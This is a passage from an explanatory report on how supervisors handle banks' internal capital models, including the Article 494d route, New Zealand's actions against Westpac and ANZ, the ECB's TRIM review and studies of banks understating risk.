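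Until 10 July 2027, a bank can use an easier route under Article 494d once for each exposure class in each legal entity. An exposure class is a broad category of borrower or loan, such as retail loans or loans to companies. The ECB prefers the bank to discuss its plans with its supervisors first, then submit a single application covering every class it wants to change. The ECB then checks that the application fits the bank's model and business strategies.

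By August 2025, at least 15% of the banks with IRB permission had applied to reduce their use of internal models, and another 25% were discussing it. Some wanted to move less important exposure classes to the standardised approach, and others wanted to switch their non-retail loans to the foundation IRB approach. These are percentages of banks, so they don't show how much lending banks will remove from their models.

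The ECB argues that banks with fewer models can comply better on the portfolios that matter to them. This is plausible because a model for EUR 300 million of loans to municipalities needs its own data, validation and audit, and the staff who maintain it could instead be fixing the model for EUR 10 billion of mortgages.

### Keeping models only where they lower capital

The danger is that a bank will keep the models that reduce its requirement and drop the ones that increase it. Suppose a bank has four portfolios with the following RWA, in billions of euros:

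| Portfolio | Internal model | Standardised approach | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Large companies | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Small businesses | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Credit cards | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 13.7 | 15.4 | 12.4 |

By choosing the lower figure each time, the bank gets a total below what either method would give for the whole business. Its RWA are EUR 1.3 billion too low if the models are right and EUR 3 billion too low if the standard weights are right. Even if both methods are correct on average, each will be too high for some portfolios and too low for others, and the bank will tend to choose the figures that are too low.

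EU law used to counter selective modelling by pushing banks to model nearly everything. The revised regulation lets them choose by exposure class, but once a bank models a class, it must in principle model all of it. So a bank can't model its safest company loans and leave the risky ones under the standard weights. The supervisor can allow exceptions, such as for immaterial portfolios.

Under the Basel rules for trading desks, a bank may not leave a desk out of its models because the standardised capital requirement is lower. It must give written reasons for its selection of desks. A desk that it leaves out must stay out for at least a year.

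Rules about motive are hard to enforce because a bank that wants to drop a model to reduce its capital requirement usually has a legitimate reason as well. The small-business model in the table, for example, might have poor data as well as a high result. A supervisor can learn more from the pattern of requests. If every model a bank wants to drop gives a higher figure than the standardised approach, and every model it wants to keep gives a lower one, the bank should have to explain the pattern. This check takes little extra work because banks already calculate both figures for the output floor.

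A strict ban on saving capital would also force a bank to keep a model that neither it nor the supervisor wanted. In the example with the LGD floor, the bank would need less capital if it gave up its LGD model and moved to the foundation approach. The ECB accepts that a bank in this position may give up its model, but on a strict reading of Article 149 the saving would count against the request. Until July 2027 the bank can use Article 494d instead. After that, supervisors will have to distinguish between a bank that escapes a correction by moving to an adequate standard figure and one that drops a sound model because the result is too high.

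## When is permission withdrawn, and what follows?

Supervisors rarely withdraw permission for an internal model, because the bank's capital ratio can fall sharply overnight even though its loans haven't changed. New Zealand's regulator gave Westpac New Zealand 18 months to put things right after the bank had used dozens of unapproved credit risk models. ANZ New Zealand, however, had replaced its approved operational risk model with an old figure scaled up for growth, and the regulator withdrew its permission to model that risk a month after the bank reported the error.

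### Westpac gets 18 months

Westpac had been disclosing since September 2016 that it was breaking some of the rules on internal models, according to interest.co.nz's *Very disappointed RBNZ increases Westpac NZ's capital requirements*. The Reserve Bank, New Zealand's central bank and bank supervisor, then made Westpac commission an independent review.

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Westpac capital requirements increased after breaching regulatory obligations* reports that Westpac had no approval for 17 of the 35 capital models it was using, or for 21 of another 32 it had used at some point since its accreditation in 2008. Banking Day's *Westpac NZ arm won't be compliant until 2019* reports that the unapproved models included those for business loans and credit cards, and that Westpac had also failed to report changes in its credit policies.

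When a bank changes a model without asking for approval, the supervisor no longer knows which model produces the capital figure, and nobody outside the bank has checked it. This is a problem even if the change improves the model, as it might if a bank re-estimated its credit card model on newer data and got better PD estimates.

The Reserve Bank raised each of Westpac's minimum capital ratios by two percentage points from the end of 2017. The table includes the 2.5% buffer that banks had to hold on top of the minimum.

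| Ratio | Minimum plus buffer before | Minimum plus buffer after | Westpac's ratio, September 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CET1 | 7.0% | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| Tier 1 | 8.5% | 10.5% | 14.0% |
| Total capital | 10.5% | 12.5% | 16.1% |

Westpac already met the new minimums, so it didn't have to raise any capital. The tighter constraint was its undertaking to keep total capital above 15.1% until it had resolved every issue, which left it one percentage point to spare. Without new capital, its risk-weighted assets could grow by less than 7%, and any dividend paid from existing capital would lower that limit.

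The two points were a precaution, and the Reserve Bank didn't present them as an estimate of how far the models understated risk.

It also gave Westpac 18 months to show that it had sufficiently addressed the problems or risk losing its accreditation. Westpac overhauled its governance, put more resources into modelling and submitted a set of new credit risk models for approval. According to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Westpac successfully completes remediation process*, the bank had "peer-leading" processes and models in a number of areas by the end. Westpac kept its accreditation, subject to several continuing requirements, and the extra two points ended on 31 December 2019, after two years.

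The deadline seems to have worked, though perhaps only for the credit models. In November 2021 the Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2021) reported material shortcomings in Westpac's risk governance, and a separate review of how the bank managed liquidity was still under way. Neither means that the credit models had deteriorated again, but a bank can repair its models under threat of losing them without becoming much better at managing other risks.

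### ANZ loses its operational risk model

In December 2014 ANZ stopped running its approved model for operational risk. It took the last result and increased it each year in line with the growth of its business, as ANZ's *Operational Risk Capital non-compliance* explains. Because this figure depended only on the size of the bank, the capital requirement would have grown at the same rate even if ANZ had suffered a series of frauds or moved into a riskier line of business.

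ANZ's staff believed that the Reserve Bank had approved the method. ANZ found the error only when it reviewed its compliance with the capital rules, as the Reserve Bank had encouraged it to do. It reported the breach on 8 April 2019.

In May, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand revoked ANZ's accreditation for operational risk and moved the bank to the standardised approach. The central bank's *Reserve Bank censures ANZ* cites a "persistent failure in its controls and attestation process". ANZ's capital requirement for operational risk rose by NZD 277 million, or around 60%, to NZD 760 million. Its CET1 ratio fell by 0.4 percentage points and its total capital ratio by 0.6. The bank had NZD 12.46 billion of capital, so it could easily absorb the increase.

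It is hard to know how much capital the error had saved ANZ, because the fair comparison is with the approved model, which ANZ had stopped running. The standardised figure is higher than the one ANZ was using, but the difference between them does not measure the saving.

In June 2019 the Reserve Bank of New Zealand ordered two independent reports on ANZ under section 95 of the law then in force (Reserve Bank of New Zealand, 2019). One covered ANZ's compliance with the capital rules since its accreditation, and the other covered the process its directors used to vouch for that compliance. ANZ hired Deloitte, with the Reserve Bank's approval, to write both.

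In November, Deloitte found several credit risk models that ANZ had been using without approval, apparently since about 2009. ANZ had sometimes asked the Reserve Bank to approve small changes to a model that had never been approved as a whole, according to MPA's *Report says a "culture of acceptance of legacy models" is to blame*. As supervisor, the Reserve Bank could have noticed this when it received the requests, so it is partly to blame for the long delay.

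### What the directors had signed

ANZ's directors had been vouching for its compliance throughout. New Zealand requires every director of a bank to sign a set of attestations, which the bank publishes with its financial disclosures. Each director states, after due enquiry, the belief that:

- the disclosure contains all the required information
- it is not false or misleading
- the bank has complied with the conditions of its registration
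- its lending to connected persons was not against the bank's interests
- it has adequate systems for controlling its material risks and is applying them properly

The Reserve Bank relied on these statements more than most supervisors would, because historically it didn't inspect banks on site. Vaughan notes in *RBNZ revokes ANZ NZ's accreditation to model its own capital requirements* that directors could face criminal and civil penalties for a false or misleading disclosure, including up to three years in prison. The International Monetary Fund had nevertheless urged the Reserve Bank in 2017 to test the attestations more rigorously.

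Deloitte's *Section 95* (2019) explains how ANZ's directors came to sign incorrect statements. Someone had failed to follow the usual procedure for confirming an approval, and the risk teams weren't clear about who was responsible. New staff inherited the method and accepted verbal assurances that it was fine. The bank's yearly audits of its registration conditions and a 2018 audit of its compliance with the capital rulebook all missed the error.

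Much of the evidence that reached the board was also negative assurance, in which a manager confirms that no problem has come to their attention. A manager can honestly say this without having checked. Positive assurance would have required someone to produce the Reserve Bank's letter approving the model, and the lack of one would have quickly exposed the problem.

Deloitte found no sign that anyone at ANZ meant to deceive the regulator. It blamed complacency and too much trust in key individuals. The Westpac review in 2017 should also have alerted ANZ, because it had shown exactly what to look for.

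The threat of prison gives directors a reason to ask questions but doesn't help them know which ones to ask. They can't check 35 models themselves, so the value of their signatures depends on the work of people several levels below them, who face no such penalty. ANZ's attestation practices evidently looked reasonable on paper, since Deloitte gave them 3 out of 5 overall, but they missed a breach for more than four years.

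In a follow-up review, reported in Scoop's *ANZ NZ Director Attestation Review Finds Marked Improvement In Governance* (2022), the Reserve Bank found that ANZ had appropriately addressed the main recommendations, although parts of the new framework were not yet fully established. It praised ANZ's move to "show me, don't tell me" governance.

### Why Westpac got time and ANZ didn't

| | Westpac | ANZ |
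|---|---|---|
| What the bank did wrong | Used 17 unapproved credit risk models, with weak controls and documentation | Replaced its approved operational risk model with a scaled-up old result |
| Who found it | The bank disclosed breaches, and independent reviewers established their extent | The bank, in a review that the Reserve Bank had encouraged |
| Fallback | Standardised approach for its modelled credit risk | Standardised approach for operational risk only |
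| Cost of the fallback | Probably very large | NZD 277 million |
| Response | Two points on minimum ratios, 15.1% undertaking, 18-month deadline | Immediate revocation, public censure, independent reports |
| Result | Kept its accreditation | Lost it for operational risk and kept it for credit risk |

The Reserve Bank's stated reasons don't fully explain why it treated Westpac and ANZ differently. It took into account that Westpac hadn't deliberately tried to reduce its capital and had stayed well above its requirements. But Deloitte found no deliberate breach at ANZ either, and the Reserve Bank called ANZ "sound and well capitalised" when it ordered the reports. The Reserve Bank also criticised ANZ for a persistent failure, yet some of Westpac's breaches went back nine years.

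The extra capital required under the fallback probably mattered more. For every NZD 100 of mortgage lending, ANZ needed just over half as much capital as Kiwibank, a smaller bank on the standardised approach, according to MPA. Some of that gap may be due to differences between the two banks' borrowers. But if Westpac's models saved it a similar amount of capital, losing them would have strained its capital position. A 53% rise in risk-weighted assets would have reduced its total capital ratio from 16.1% to 10.5%, the ordinary minimum plus buffer.

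ANZ also had no model left to repair, because it had shut down its approved model more than four years earlier. The Reserve Bank was already proposing to put every bank on a standardised approach for operational risk, so an 18-month deadline would have required ANZ to rebuild a model that the regulator wanted to abolish.

The best evidence for this explanation is how the Reserve Bank treated ANZ's credit models. They had the same fault as Westpac's, and the Reserve Bank had censured ANZ only months before. Yet it announced no revocation and no capital add-on. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *ANZ capital requirements s95 report completed* (2020) says it would work with ANZ to make sure the bank addressed the problems. If the Reserve Bank revoked permission mainly to punish persistent carelessness, it had a good opportunity to do so here.

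This approach is defensible, since the rules are meant to ensure adequate capital and sound models. But it makes revocation least likely for the banks that would lose the most from it. It may also weaken banks' incentive to report errors. ANZ found its own error, reported it and lost its permission a month later, though in an earlier case the Reserve Bank took no enforcement action when ANZ asked about its treatment of some credit facilities, partly because the bank had raised the issue itself.

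### Why full revocation is rare

According to the Dutch central bank (DNB, 2009), when a bank no longer meets the requirements, DNB and the bank will generally first consider whether they can adjust the model, rather than move straight to withdrawing permission. If the model understates risk and the bank can't fix it immediately, the bank adds a margin of conservatism to its estimates while it keeps working on the repair. DNB prefers the bank to apply the margin to the faulty parameter, but may accept a temporary addition to the capital requirement instead.

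DNB concedes that, strictly speaking, the bank no longer has a validated model during this period. DNB said this in 2009, before the ECB took over supervision of the largest Dutch banks, but the ECB's limitations follow much the same logic. In *Severity over quantity*, Beyer and Kund count 267 inspections of internal models between 2014 and 2020 that ended in a limitation. The extra CET1 capital came to tens of billions of euros.

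Supervisors have several reasons to prefer a correction to withdrawal, and the strongest is how much withdrawal can raise a bank's capital requirement. Suppose a bank has EUR 15 billion of capital and EUR 100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 15%, and must keep that ratio above 10.5%. If it loses permission for all its models and the standardised approach raises its risk-weighted assets to EUR 150 billion, its ratio falls to 10% and it is EUR 750 million short of capital. It then has to raise new capital or shed about EUR 7 billion of risk-weighted assets, equivalent to about EUR 20 billion of mortgages at a 35% risk weight.

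The supervisor is also likely to withdraw permission at a bad time. A model that understates defaults can look fine for years and then fail in a recession, when losses are already reducing the bank's capital and new shareholders are hard to find. If the supervisor revokes permission then, the bank may stop lending when its customers most need credit.

Investors and depositors might also panic, because they can't easily tell from a revocation whether a bank forgot to get an approval or has had the wrong capital figures for years. This is presumably why the Reserve Bank kept repeating that ANZ was sound. ANZ coped, but it had lost only a small part of its permission, so its case is little evidence of how markets would react if a large bank lost all its credit models.

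Revocation stops a bank from using a model for its capital requirement, but the bank can still use the model's ratings to decide who gets a loan. The effect on risk management is therefore a weaker reason against revocation than it first appears. Revocation can still undermine everyday decisions, because regulators expect a bank to use its models to approve loans, set prices and allocate capital. This danger is more gradual, since a bank that no longer saves capital with its models may stop paying for the data and staff that keep them accurate.

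Finally, the bank must be able to run the standard calculation. This requires details that its own models may not use in the same form, such as each property's value under the regulator's definition or each company's external rating. ANZ could switch at once because operational risk needs only one formula for the whole bank, but switching hundreds of thousands of loans takes much more work. This obstacle is shrinking because the output floor requires banks with models to calculate the standardised result anyway.

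These reasons justify delaying revocation more than tolerating the model permanently. A supervisor that worries about a sudden fall can announce the revocation a year ahead, or raise a floor in steps until it reaches the standardised result. By the end of either process, the bank has the capital and data to do without the model.

### What happens in private

It is hard to say how often supervisors in other countries withdraw permission. New Zealand's regulator published both the breach and the remedy, but supervisors elsewhere often keep inspection results confidential. Beyer and Kund had to collect their 267 cases by hand from supervisory files. They also note that public sources report very few losses from faulty credit risk models, whereas the number in supervisory data is "larger by orders of magnitude". Public information on revocations could also be this incomplete.

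Confidentiality would also hide cases in which a bank acts before the supervisor formally revokes or refuses permission. A supervisor can tell a bank privately that it expects to revoke a permission, and the bank can then apply to give up the model. Outsiders would see a voluntary simplification, like those many euro area banks are now requesting for ordinary reasons. A bank might also withdraw an application after hearing that the supervisor would refuse it. The public would learn of either case, if at all, from a line about "model changes" in the bank's accounts.

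The threat of revocation may have most of its effect without being carried out. Westpac repaired its models under such a threat, and the public knows this only because the Reserve Bank announced the deadline. A low number of revocations could therefore be a sign of strength, if private threats often work, or of weakness, if supervisors never make them.

### New Zealand's rules today

New Zealand now makes it harder for a bank to lose track of its approvals. Under the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *BPR120 Capital Adequacy Process Requirements* (2023), an accredited bank must keep a compendium of all its models and follow a set process for changing them in order to use a model to calculate its capital ratios.

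The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's draft *Deposit Takers (Internal Models) Standard 2027*, due in 2028, makes this explicit. It bars a bank from using any model that isn't in the compendium, unless the Reserve Bank agrees otherwise. The bank must review the compendium every year and send the Reserve Bank a copy each time. The Reserve Bank can then compare it with its own record of approvals, which would have caught the problems at both Westpac and ANZ if the banks had listed their models honestly and completely.

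Banks will no longer be able to model operational risk, which ANZ has been unable to do since it lost its accreditation in 2019. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Capital requirements for banks in New Zealand* still describes all four large banks as accredited for both credit and operational risk, and does not mention ANZ's revocation.

A change described on the same page affects revocation more directly. Since January 2022, a bank's risk-weighted assets have had to be at least 85% of the standardised result, a stricter floor than Basel's 72.5%. According to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Internal Models Standard Guidance Note*, the planned rules will also require the bank to multiply its modelled credit risk figure by 1.2 before applying the floor.

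For the EUR 10 billion mortgage book, risk-weighted assets are EUR 1.5 billion under the model and EUR 3.5 billion under the standardised approach. Under New Zealand's planned rules, the multiplier would raise the modelled figure to EUR 1.8 billion and the floor would raise it further to EUR 2.98 billion. Withdrawing permission to use the model would then add only EUR 0.52 billion to risk-weighted assets, compared with EUR 2 billion without the multiplier and the floor.

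With an 85% floor, withdrawing permission can't raise a bank's risk-weighted assets by more than about 18%. Westpac's 2017 capital ratio of 16.1%, for example, would have fallen to 13.7% at worst. The Reserve Bank could therefore withdraw permission for a large bank's credit models without causing the kind of shortfall that makes supervisors hesitate, which would make a threat like the one it made to Westpac more credible. But the threat would also deter the bank less, because the models would be saving it much less capital.

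## What did the euro area's review of 65 banks find and impose?

The ECB inspected internal models at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019 and recorded more than 5,800 findings. It let the banks keep using the models but ordered them to make corrections. It estimated that its decisions would raise the banks' risk-weighted assets (RWA) by about EUR 275 billion, or 12% of the RWA covered by those models. The inspections were part of the Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM), which ran from 2016 to 2021. TRIM was the largest project the ECB's bank supervisors had ever carried out, and it is probably the largest use of graduated remedies anywhere.

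### How the ECB chose and inspected the models

The ECB launched TRIM because risk alone couldn't explain the differences between banks' risk weights. Some of the unexplained differences came from banks breaking the rules, and others from national supervisors interpreting the same rules differently. The ECB wanted to remove both, and wanted its inspectors to judge models the same way in every country.

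The 65 banks held more than 85% of the assets of all the banks the ECB supervises directly. For trading, the ECB could examine nearly every approved model. These were the market risk models of 31 banks and the models eight banks used for counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other side of a trade defaults. The ECB left out operational risk models because the Basel Committee was about to abolish them.

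The banks had too many credit risk models for the ECB to inspect them all, so it selected those that covered the most lending and those that seemed to perform badly, for example in the bank's own validation or in the EBA's comparisons between banks. It carried out 85 investigations of models for retail and small-business loans and 76 of models for loans that rarely default, such as those to large companies and other banks. The models investigated covered 66% of the lending in the portfolios under review.

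Because the ECB looked for weak models, its results probably make the average model look somewhat worse than it was. But the inspected models covered two thirds of the lending, so the bias can't be very large when the results are weighted by the amount lent.

An investigation took about 30 weeks, including 14 at the bank. Teams averaged eight or nine people. The ECB didn't have enough inspectors, so it also hired consultants and barred them from related work for a time afterwards. Every team used the same data requests and tests. Specialists from the ECB or another country then checked each report, so that a flaw graded F3 in Spain would also be graded F3 in Germany. Consistent grades were important because the remedies depended on them.

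### What the inspectors found

About 30% of the findings, or roughly 1,700, were serious deficiencies, rated F3 or F4 for severity. Investigations of retail or small-business models produced 24 findings on average and just over 50 at most.

The estimates of loss given default (LGD) were the weakest part. The inspectors recorded at least one severe LGD finding in 95% of the retail and small-business investigations that covered LGD, compared with 67% for the probability of default (PD). A bank can estimate a PD by counting which borrowers defaulted. To estimate an LGD, it has to follow the money for years after each default, through repayments, legal costs and the sale of the collateral, and many banks did this badly:

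- In about a third of cases, the bank couldn't connect a restructured loan to the loan it had replaced.
- About 32% of the banks didn't explicitly take account of defaults on which they were still collecting money.
- In 11% of cases, the bank made no adjustment for the higher losses in a downturn.

Leaving out the unfinished cases can make a bank's LGD estimate much too low. Suppose 100 borrowers default. The bank has closed 60 of the cases, with an average loss of 10%, and will eventually lose an average of 30% on the other 40. If it uses only the closed cases, it estimates an LGD of 10%. The correct figure is 18%, so the capital requirement would be 44% too low.

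The results for loans that rarely default were about as bad. Reviewers made at least one severe finding on PD or LGD in 96% of these investigations, often because the bank had too few defaults of its own and no suitable outside data. In market risk, they made a severe finding on the value-at-risk method in about 60% of the investigations.

The total of 5,800 findings should be interpreted with caution, however. Around 7% of the findings on retail and small-business models concerned only drafts or guidelines that were not yet in force. Other findings arose because a national supervisor had previously accepted the practice or had never given clear guidance. A severe finding can also concern governance or data management without any proven effect on capital.

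More than 70% of the retail and small-business investigations ended without a severe finding on how the bank calculated its default rates.

### From a wrong average to a binding order

Even so, a default rate is a good example of how a small error becomes a supervisory measure, because an inspector can check the arithmetic. The ECB's hypothetical growing bank, mentioned earlier, has these seven years of data:

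| Year | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 25 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 800 | 30 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 35 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 1,500 | 40 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1,800 | 45 | 2.5% |
| 6 | 2,100 | 50 | 2.4% |
| 7 | 2,400 | 55 | 2.3% |

The required simple average of the yearly default rates is 3.1%, but pooling all the years (280 defaults divided by 10,300 borrowers) gives 2.7%. The simple average gives each year 14% of the weight, while pooling gives 23% to the last and best year and 5% to the first and worst.

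A bank that grows during good times will therefore understate its PD. If the EUR 10 billion mortgage book had these default rates and an LGD of 12%, the capital requirement would be EUR 226 million instead of EUR 242 million, or about 7% too low. This can happen unintentionally, and pooling the data may look like the more natural method. In about 20% of the retail and small-business models, the bank had weighted the years by the number of observations, which is equivalent to pooling. For retail loans, the law allows banks to depart from the simple average, but only to give recent years more weight where this improves the prediction.

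Some banks made a related error by counting customers who had no loan or credit line. If 20 of 1,000 borrowers default, the default rate is 2%. Adding 200 customers who have nothing to default on lowers it to 1.7%.

In both cases, the ECB ordered the bank to change its calculation and considered a limitation to correct the capital requirement in the meantime. It gave a different kind of order when the inspectors couldn't say that the bank was wrong:

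| Problem | Example | What the ECB ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation gap | The model ranks borrowers well, but the bank hasn't fully recorded why it chose the factors that predict default | Complete the analysis or the documentation |
| Unexplained choice | The bank uses only the last five years of defaults and can't show that they include enough bad years | Justify the choice or change it |
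| Clear error | The bank pools all years to calculate its average default rate | Change the calculation |

The ECB directly ordered changes more often where the rules were precise. About two thirds of the findings on LGD in retail and small-business models led to such an order. Where the rules left the method to the bank, the ECB more often asked for an explanation. This is fair to a bank with good reasons for an unusual choice. But a bank that chose a period because it produced a low PD may still be able to justify it persuasively, and the supervisor then has to decide whether to believe the justification.

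Where no binding rule applied, the ECB could only make a recommendation, even when the effect on the estimate was clear. Suppose a borrower defaults on EUR 100, and the bank recovers EUR 20 after two years, EUR 10 after three and EUR 5 after four. The loss given default is 69.5% if the bank discounts these recoveries at 5.5% a year, and 66.7% if it uses 2%. The EBA's guidelines prescribed the method that gives the higher discount rate, but they were not due to become binding until 2022. Until then, a bank could keep using the lower rate and hold 4% less capital for the same loan.

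### What the decisions cost the banks

The ECB followed the inspections with 253 decisions. It paused issuing them for about six months when the pandemic began, and was still completing 55 of them when it published its results in April 2021. Of the 253 decisions, 186 (the 74% mentioned earlier) contained at least one limitation, for a total of 319 limitations. Banks had less than a year to meet a quarter of their obligations and a year or more to meet the rest.

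The risk-weighted assets covered by the inspected models rose from EUR 2,248 billion to EUR 2,523 billion. At the 8% minimum, the extra EUR 275 billion requires EUR 22 billion of capital. Credit risk models accounted for more than 90% of the increase, mostly those for loans that rarely default, where the ECB relied heavily on floors.

Banks' CET1 ratios fell by an average of 71 basis points (0.71 percentage points). For example, a bank with EUR 15 billion of CET1 and EUR 100 billion of RWA would see this fall if its RWA rose by EUR 5 billion. The median fall was only 51 basis points, because some banks lost far more than the rest. The effects of individual investigations also varied widely, with a median increase of 10% in the RWA they covered and an average increase of 26%.

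This spread suggests that the ECB distinguished between good and bad models. If it had only wanted more capital from every bank, it could have applied one multiplier to all 65 without three years of inspections.

Canepa (2021), in *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk*, told Reuters' readers that the banks had undercounted their RWA by EUR 275 billion. The ECB (2021) itself announced that the banks "held more risks than they previously estimated". Both statements go further than the evidence, for two reasons:

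- The ECB often set a floor precisely because it couldn't measure the error. The resulting increase shows how far the bank's figure was below the floor, not how far it was below the truth.
- The total includes the effect of model changes that banks had asked for themselves. The ECB had combined 81 of the 200 investigations with a request of this kind, and 30% of its decisions approved a material change.

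The total also leaves out the effect of the repairs the ECB ordered. The ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models* explains that this effect can't be estimated in advance, because it depends on how each bank chooses to make the repairs. A bank that collects better data on its losses might find that its LGD should be higher or lower than the limitation assumed. The EUR 275 billion is therefore best read as an estimate of the decisions' immediate effect, based mostly on data from the start of each inspection.

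### Did the banks' estimates move closer together?

One aim of TRIM was to reduce differences between banks that had nothing to do with risk, and the ECB tried to measure its success for LGD. It took the average LGDs that banks had reported for large companies and for other financial institutions at the end of 2019, recalculated them as if the ECB's limitations applied, and compared the spread before and after. The spread narrowed considerably, especially for unsecured loans, where collateral can't explain differences between banks' estimates.

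This is a simulation, and floors narrow the spread almost automatically. Suppose five banks estimate average LGDs of 25%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 45% for unsecured loans to large companies, and the ECB imposes a floor of 45% on the first three. Their figures rise to 45%, and the gap between the highest and lowest figures shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5. The gap would shrink by the same amount even if the 25% estimate had been correct because that bank was unusually good at recovering money.

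The ECB also assumed that a portfolio with a floor would have an average LGD of exactly 45% on its unsecured loans. The true average can be higher, because the floor leaves estimates above 45% unchanged. The ECB acknowledges that the floors necessarily reduce the spread, and that the real figures may behave differently because the inspected models often cover only part of a portfolio.

The comparison shows that the limitations removed a lot of variation from the capital requirements while they lasted, which is useful if the variation was mostly error. To show that the banks became better at estimating losses, which this comparison can't do, the ECB would have to compare the repaired models after lifting the limitations, ideally with the losses the banks went on to suffer.

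### How banks reacted before any decision

Some banks began changing their models before the inspectors arrived. They knew roughly what to expect because the ECB had published the first version of its guide to internal models in February 2017, shortly before the first inspections. Publishing the criteria in advance makes an inspection a less accurate record of how bad the models were, but a supervisor should accept that because the purpose is to improve the models, not to catch banks out.

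Other banks withdrew their requests to change a model when they realised the new version would not comply. Banks withdrew their applications in five of the 200 investigations. Withdrawal keeps a bad new model out of use but leaves the old one in place, and the old one may be no better.

A third group of banks asked to give up some of their models and return to the standardised approach or the foundation version of IRB. The ECB doesn't say how many banks did so. The EUR 275 billion counts only limitations and approved model changes, so the review's full effect on capital was probably larger.

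### What has happened since 2021

The ECB does not appear to have published how many of the 319 limitations it has lifted. Based on the deadlines, most of the repairs should have been due by the end of 2022 or soon afterwards, but the ECB can extend deadlines. A count of ended limitations would also overstate progress if it included those the ECB had replaced with new ones, as it sometimes did during TRIM.

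The repairs also created a lot of work for the ECB. A bank that rebuilds a model usually needs approval for the new version, and until October 2026 this normally meant another investigation. The ECB had too few inspectors for these requests even before TRIM, and it completed the review with the help of consultants and staff borrowed from other inspections. From 2020 it received another wave of requests from banks that were correcting their TRIM findings and adapting to the EBA's new modelling rules at the same time.

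The effect was still visible in 2025, when the ECB's 74 investigations mainly served to decide whether banks could use new or changed models. The ECB had launched 78 the year before, according to PwC Legal. At most seven of the 2025 investigations were not prompted by a bank's application, compared with 119 of the 200 during TRIM.

The ECB said in August 2025 that it would gradually start more investigations on its own initiative, in areas that need more attention. It said this more targeted approach is now possible because several years of supervisory work have made banks' models more reliable and consistent. This is plausible, since banks have had to correct or rebuild many of their most important models under much more detailed rules.

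But in 2021, when many of the repairs had barely begun, the ECB wrote that once banks had properly dealt with the findings, "there should be no doubt as to the reliability of these models". Its supervisors can see from their files how far banks have met that condition, but outsiders can't. A published yearly count of the limitations imposed, lifted and replaced would let outsiders check without revealing anything about a particular bank.

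## Do these measures make banks' models more reliable?

Multipliers, add-ons and floors raise banks' capital requirements, but there is little causal evidence that they make the models more accurate. The evidence that banks understate risk is much stronger. Three studies found that they do so more when they are short of capital or when the estimate determines how much capital they need. European data suggest that models have improved since then, but nobody has separated the effect of supervisors' remedies from that of stricter rules.

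### Banks understate risk when it pays

Trading models are the easiest to check, because a researcher can compare each VaR figure with the losses that follow. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) did this in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* for 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe, using their published accounts from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 overshootings per quarter however risky the portfolio is, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR.

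Overshootings averaged an apparently acceptable 0.54 per quarter, but the average was 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 during 2007–2009. A bank also had 1.17 more overshootings in the quarter after its equity fell by one standard deviation. The comparison allows for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter, so neither a generally poor model nor a market crash explains this result.

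Some banks may instead have been less prepared for the crisis, which would explain both their lost capital and their worse models. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks just below and just above the threshold of five overshootings in a year, where the capital multiplier starts to rise. Those just above it had almost five times as many overshootings in the next quarter. Banks have a reason to stay below the threshold, but once they cross it they have already incurred much of the penalty. The result is suggestive, but overshootings tend to cluster, and a sample of 16 banks can't include many cases close to the threshold.

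Credit risk models are harder to check because defaults are rare and slow. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) addresses this problem by comparing different banks' estimates for the same company, using German loan data. From 2007, 45 German banks moved to the IRB approach one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, two banks could therefore lend to the same company while only one used its PD estimate to set its capital requirement. Both were estimating the company's chance of default in the next year, so their estimates should have been about equal.

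The probabilities of default (PDs) used to set capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower, which reduced the requirement for a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%. Yet losses and interest rates on these loans were similar or higher, so the banks seem to have charged for risk that their PDs left out. Replacing the reported PDs with actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for the internal ratings-based (IRB) loans by EUR 34.7 billion, or 76%.

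That total is rough. A PD should reflect an average over good and bad years, and the data, which end in 2012, include a deep recession. But the gap appeared in every year, including during the recovery.

The cause may not have been deliberate manipulation. Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the PDs of existing loans when a portfolio moved to the IRB approach. But in 2010, PDs fell short of actual default rates by about one percentage point more for loans granted in the year after the reform than for loans granted in the year before it. One possible explanation is that a model underestimates some borrowers' risk by accident. The bank then lends more to those borrowers because their loans need less capital, so the model becomes less accurate overall without anyone altering it.

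*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the PDs that 15 US banks reported for large loans they shared, using data on 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. One bank's PDs were on average 25% below the median of the banks sharing the loan, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital reported lower PDs. A Tier 1 ratio one percentage point lower was associated with PDs 0.07 percentage points lower.

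The effect was stronger for large loans, risky borrowers and private companies, which outsiders know least about. The PDs of weakly capitalised banks also explained less of the interest rates on their loans, which suggests that these banks left information out of their estimates. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), supports the same conclusion. But the comparison measures how far banks' estimates differ, so it can't show which banks predicted defaults correctly. Some of the banks were also still in a parallel run, so their estimates didn't yet determine their capital requirements.

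Plosser and Santos found no such link between capital and LGD, which was the weakest part of the models in TRIM. Many LGD errors may therefore come more from poor data than from the wish to save capital. If so, a supervisor would achieve more by making the bank fix its records than by making the errors expensive.

All three studies use data from before TRIM and the final Basel III rules. They are good evidence that the incentive exists and that approval and back-testing didn't remove it. They provide little evidence of how accurate banks' models are today.

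### More capital or better models?

In April 2021 the ECB announced that TRIM had made banks' models more reliable and comparable. TRIM did raise banks' capital requirements, but most of the corrections to the models were not yet due, so the ECB could hardly have known how well the corrected models would work.

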